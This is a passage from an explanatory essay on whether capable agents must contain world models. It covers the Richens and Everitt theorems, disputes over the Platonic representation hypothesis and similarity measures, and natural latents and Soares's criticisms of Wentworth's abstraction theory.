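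The proof uses the mixtures at which the agent changes its decision. Take the earlier example in which it rains with probability 0.3, and the street is wet with probability 0.9 if it rains and 0.1 if it doesn't. An agent bets on whether the street is wet, without looking. Normally the street is wet with probability 0.34, so the agent bets on "dry". Suppose someone hoses down the street with a known probability. The agent should switch to "wet" when this probability passes 0.24. If we also prevent rain, the switch happens at 0.44. From these two numbers we can work out how likely the street is to be wet with and without preventing rain, and the difference shows that rain affects whether the street is wet.

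If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the reconstruction is approximate and may miss weak causal links. When the agent's regret (its shortfall from the best possible expected payoff) is small, the error grows in proportion to it. Richens and Everitt acknowledge that requiring the agent to adapt to every local intervention is very demanding, but they expect that an agent that adapts to fewer would still have to learn part of the causal model. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result in 2025 to some sequential decisions in which the agent's actions do affect its environment.

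### What agents must know to reach many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related result for agents that pursue many goals in one environment. The environment has finitely many states, and the probabilities of moving between them don't change over time. The agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. It follows a deterministic policy, and for any goal that is a sequence of up to n subgoals, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

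Anyone who can query this policy can estimate the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another. The error is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For instance, suppose an action succeeds half the time and δ is 0.1. The error is at most 0.075 if the agent can handle 100 subgoals, and at most 0.0075 if it can handle 10,000.

The method gives the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Suppose a robot's attempts to open a door succeed 70% of the time. We ask it to make 100 attempts and to commit, with its first action, to succeeding either at most k times or more than k times. A competent robot will choose "more than k" when k is small and "at most k" when k is large, so we can read the probability from the value of k where it switches, which is near 70.

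This doesn't work for an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be optimal without its policy revealing anything about the probabilities. They also tested their method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's assumptions did not hold, but the average error still shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

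Two papers weaken the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) allows agents that act at random and see only part of the environment's state. For random policies in fully observed environments, the proof requires δ to be below one half. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires good performance only on average across a set of tests, and also derives what an agent must remember.

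The sealed box illustrates the argument about memory. An agent sees the first result and bets on the second. The best policy is to bet that the results will match, which wins 82% of the time. An agent whose memory is the same after heads and after tails can win only half its bets, 39% fewer than the best policy. An agent that does nearly as well as possible must therefore remember the first result.

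### Which variables these theorems recover

The theorems give no reason to prefer Alice's model of the box to Bob's, because both models lead to the same bets. An agent has to remember the first result, but it doesn't have to represent a coin.

The theorems take the variables as given. Richens and Everitt's agent must adapt to interventions on a particular set of variables. Richens and colleagues start with a set of states, and they say it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about latent variables if it couldn't observe the whole state. Their theorem also doesn't show how the agent uses its world model, or that any part of the agent corresponds to a particular state.

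What an agent must learn also depends on what it is competent at. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent needs to know which of two simultaneous variables causes the other if it adapts to interventions on them, but not if it only handles new goals in a fixed environment.

One of Nayebi's corollaries is closer to the result Wentworth and Lorell want. It states that, under certain minimality assumptions, two agents whose average regret approaches zero must make the same decision-relevant distinctions, up to a reversible relabelling. These assumptions play much the same role as limited bandwidth in Wentworth and Lorell's argument, and someone would still have to show that trained systems satisfy them. Nayebi also notes that no theorem of this type can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals don't depend on.

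### Are trained networks becoming more alike?

Wentworth and Lorell think that convergence is already common in practice. They cite human language, the many features in neural networks that people can interpret, and the success of merging networks. The merging evidence is weaker than it may seem, because their source is about combining fine-tuned language models, which often start from the same trained network and so don't have to converge independently.

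They also cite the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. As *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes it, images and text are projections of a common underlying reality, and models come to represent that reality in increasingly similar ways as they grow and improve. Huh and colleagues supported this by measuring the similarity between different kinds of networks.

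*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that these measurements can give wider or deeper networks higher similarity scores simply because of their size. One reason is that researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers to compare, while two 48-layer networks have 2,304. If the scores were independent and followed a bell curve, the best would typically be about 2.6 standard deviations above average in the first case and 3.5 in the second, even if the networks had nothing in common.

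Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by comparing each score with the scores that random shuffling produces. The results depended on the kind of similarity:

- **Global similarity.** Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares how similar each network makes every pair of inputs. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence on measures of this kind disappeared.
- **Local neighbourhoods.** Other measures check whether an input has the same nearest neighbours in both networks. With 1,000 inputs and 10 neighbours each, unrelated networks would share about 1% of the neighbours by chance. On these measures, substantial agreement remained, even between networks trained on images and on text.

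The exact distances between neighbours did not show the same agreement. For example, two networks might both place a photograph of a wolf next to photographs of dogs, but at different distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that the global and local measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret.

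The dispute continued into October 2026. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that the correction itself can remove the global trend when it is applied to the best match over many layers. They conclude that the question of global convergence is still open.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that, among language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, untrained models had an average CKA of 0.864, while trained models averaged 0.612. Training made the models less alike by this measure, so a high score can reflect shared architecture instead of shared knowledge. Among trained models, similarity was greatest in the layers that process the input and on hard problems where the models reasoned badly.

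*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming", but adds that researchers don't agree on what the representations converge to. The most secure result so far seems to be that the representations agree on which inputs are neighbours.

#### Convergence caused by the training method

Networks may also converge because of how people train them. Ziyin and Chuang study deep linear networks, in which each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix, in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*. These networks have many equally good solutions. In the simplest case, two layers that together multiply a number by 6 could multiply it by 2 and then 3, or by 1 and then 6. The output is the same, but the value after the first layer is different.

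Ziyin and Chuang prove that if two networks are trained with stochastic gradient descent (a standard method that uses small random batches of data), every layer of one will match every layer of the other, up to a rotation. This happens even though most of the best solutions don't give two networks the same internal representation. The result holds for networks of different widths and depths, and even for certain differences in their training data.

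They attribute the result to a bias from the randomness of training, and they identify at least six ways the match can fail. It is unclear how much of this carries over to nonlinear networks. But in this model, making good predictions isn't enough to produce convergence, which also depends on the training method. Wentworth and Lorell don't mention this kind of cause in their two arguments.

### Similar representations and natural latents

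Two networks could have perfectly similar representations without having learned a natural latent. In the four-by-four table, for example, both could store the exact value of X1. That value contains 2 bits, of which only the 1-bit label is redundant.

A global measure could also give a low score to two networks that both represent the natural latent. This could happen if one network stored the label along with other details of X1, the other stored it along with other details of X2, and most of the activity came from those other details.

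A direct test would choose two observables, such as the left and right halves of a photograph, and measure how well a network's feature meets the mediation and redundancy conditions. There seem to be no published tests like this on large trained networks. Kirchner's experiments come close, but they measured the total cost of a set of features, not each feature's mediation and redundancy errors.

Redundancy would be fairly easy to test by training one program to predict the feature from the left half and another to predict it from the right half. If a program's average log loss on new photographs is 0.1 bits, the redundancy error for that half is at most about 0.1 bits.

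Mediation is harder to establish, because we would have to show that the two halves share no other information once we know the feature. If a program that already has the feature predicts the right half better when also given the left half, mediation fails. But if we find no such program, the halves may still be dependent in a way that is hard to detect, as they would be if one contained an encrypted copy of the other. Artificial data would avoid this problem, since we could calculate the mediation and redundancy errors exactly. We could also vary the width of a network's narrowest layer to test whether limited bandwidth leads it to learn the natural latent.

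### Shared data and human scales

Networks may also resemble each other because they learn from similar data. Photographs and text both show the world at the scale of human life, and people choose what to photograph and write about. A vision model and a language model may arrive at similar concepts of a car because people drive, photograph and talk about cars. *Convergence Without Understanding* attributes the similarity that remains after training to shared architecture and shared data statistics. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) also objects to inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations, though it accepts that the hypothesis could be read as a more modest claim about shared statistical models.

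The theory of natural latents partly requires shared data. Its translation theorem applies to agents who agree on the probabilities of the observables, and the simplest way to reach agreement is to learn from the same data. If people only want to communicate with systems trained on human data, it may not matter that this data is unusual. But evidence of convergence among such systems gives little reason to expect the same concepts from a system that learns mainly from, say, protein simulations.

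The temperature of a gas is the best reply to the objection about human scales. Molecular collisions soon make the detailed starting positions useless for prediction, while the total energy of an isolated gas stays the same. This would be just as true for an observer with different senses, but they would need temperature only if they were interested in large regions of the gas. Someone who tracked a few molecules for a billionth of a second would need other variables.

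Animals provide some evidence that doesn't depend on human data. *Convergence Without Understanding* notes that the early visual systems of many mammals detect edges and their orientations, and attributes this to the statistics of natural images. But mammals also share ancestors, which could explain the similarity. The later stages that plan and control movement differ much more between species. This pattern fits a limited form of convergence, in which learners find the same simple features but build different concepts from them.

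### Criticism of the earlier theorems

Nate Soares, who had hoped to develop a similar theory at MIRI, criticised Wentworth's work on abstraction before the theory of natural latents existed. He thought many of Wentworth's intuitions were good, but he found that the mathematics supported much less than Wentworth claimed.

One of Soares's criticisms concerned a theorem about infinitely many variables. Suppose we repeatedly pick a variable and resample it given all the others. This doesn't change some quantities, and once we know them, variables far along the sequence give almost no further information about any given feature of the system. Soares objected that the theorem holds only in the limit and gives no useful bound for a finite number of variables. He concluded that it couldn't explain a concept such as "window", because there are only finitely many windows.

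Natural latents largely answer this objection. Their theorems apply to as few as two observables and state how large the errors can be.

Soares's second objection is harder to answer. Wentworth had also relied on a theorem about data that can be summarized briefly, as many rolls of a die can be by counting how often each number came up. The theorem shows what form the probabilities must take if a short summary exists. Soares asked why short summaries exist so often, and Wentworth agreed that this was a large gap. Similarly, the theorems about natural latents show what follows if two parts of the world have a good natural latent, but they don't show that most parts have one.

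Soares also guessed that a definition loose enough to include windows would include a great many natural abstractions. Which ones a mind uses would depend heavily on its structure, training and goals. The example of the 20 shared facts supports this guess, since a system with room for only five has to choose among them.

Wentworth and Lorell can reply that translation doesn't require Bob to pay attention to Alice's concept, as long as his latent explains all the dependence between the observables. But a system with no use for a concept may not meet this condition. If a robot sorts bicycles by shape and ignores colour, its latents don't explain why two patches of the same bicycle have matching colours. The theorem then doesn't show that the robot's latents determine the bicycle's colour.
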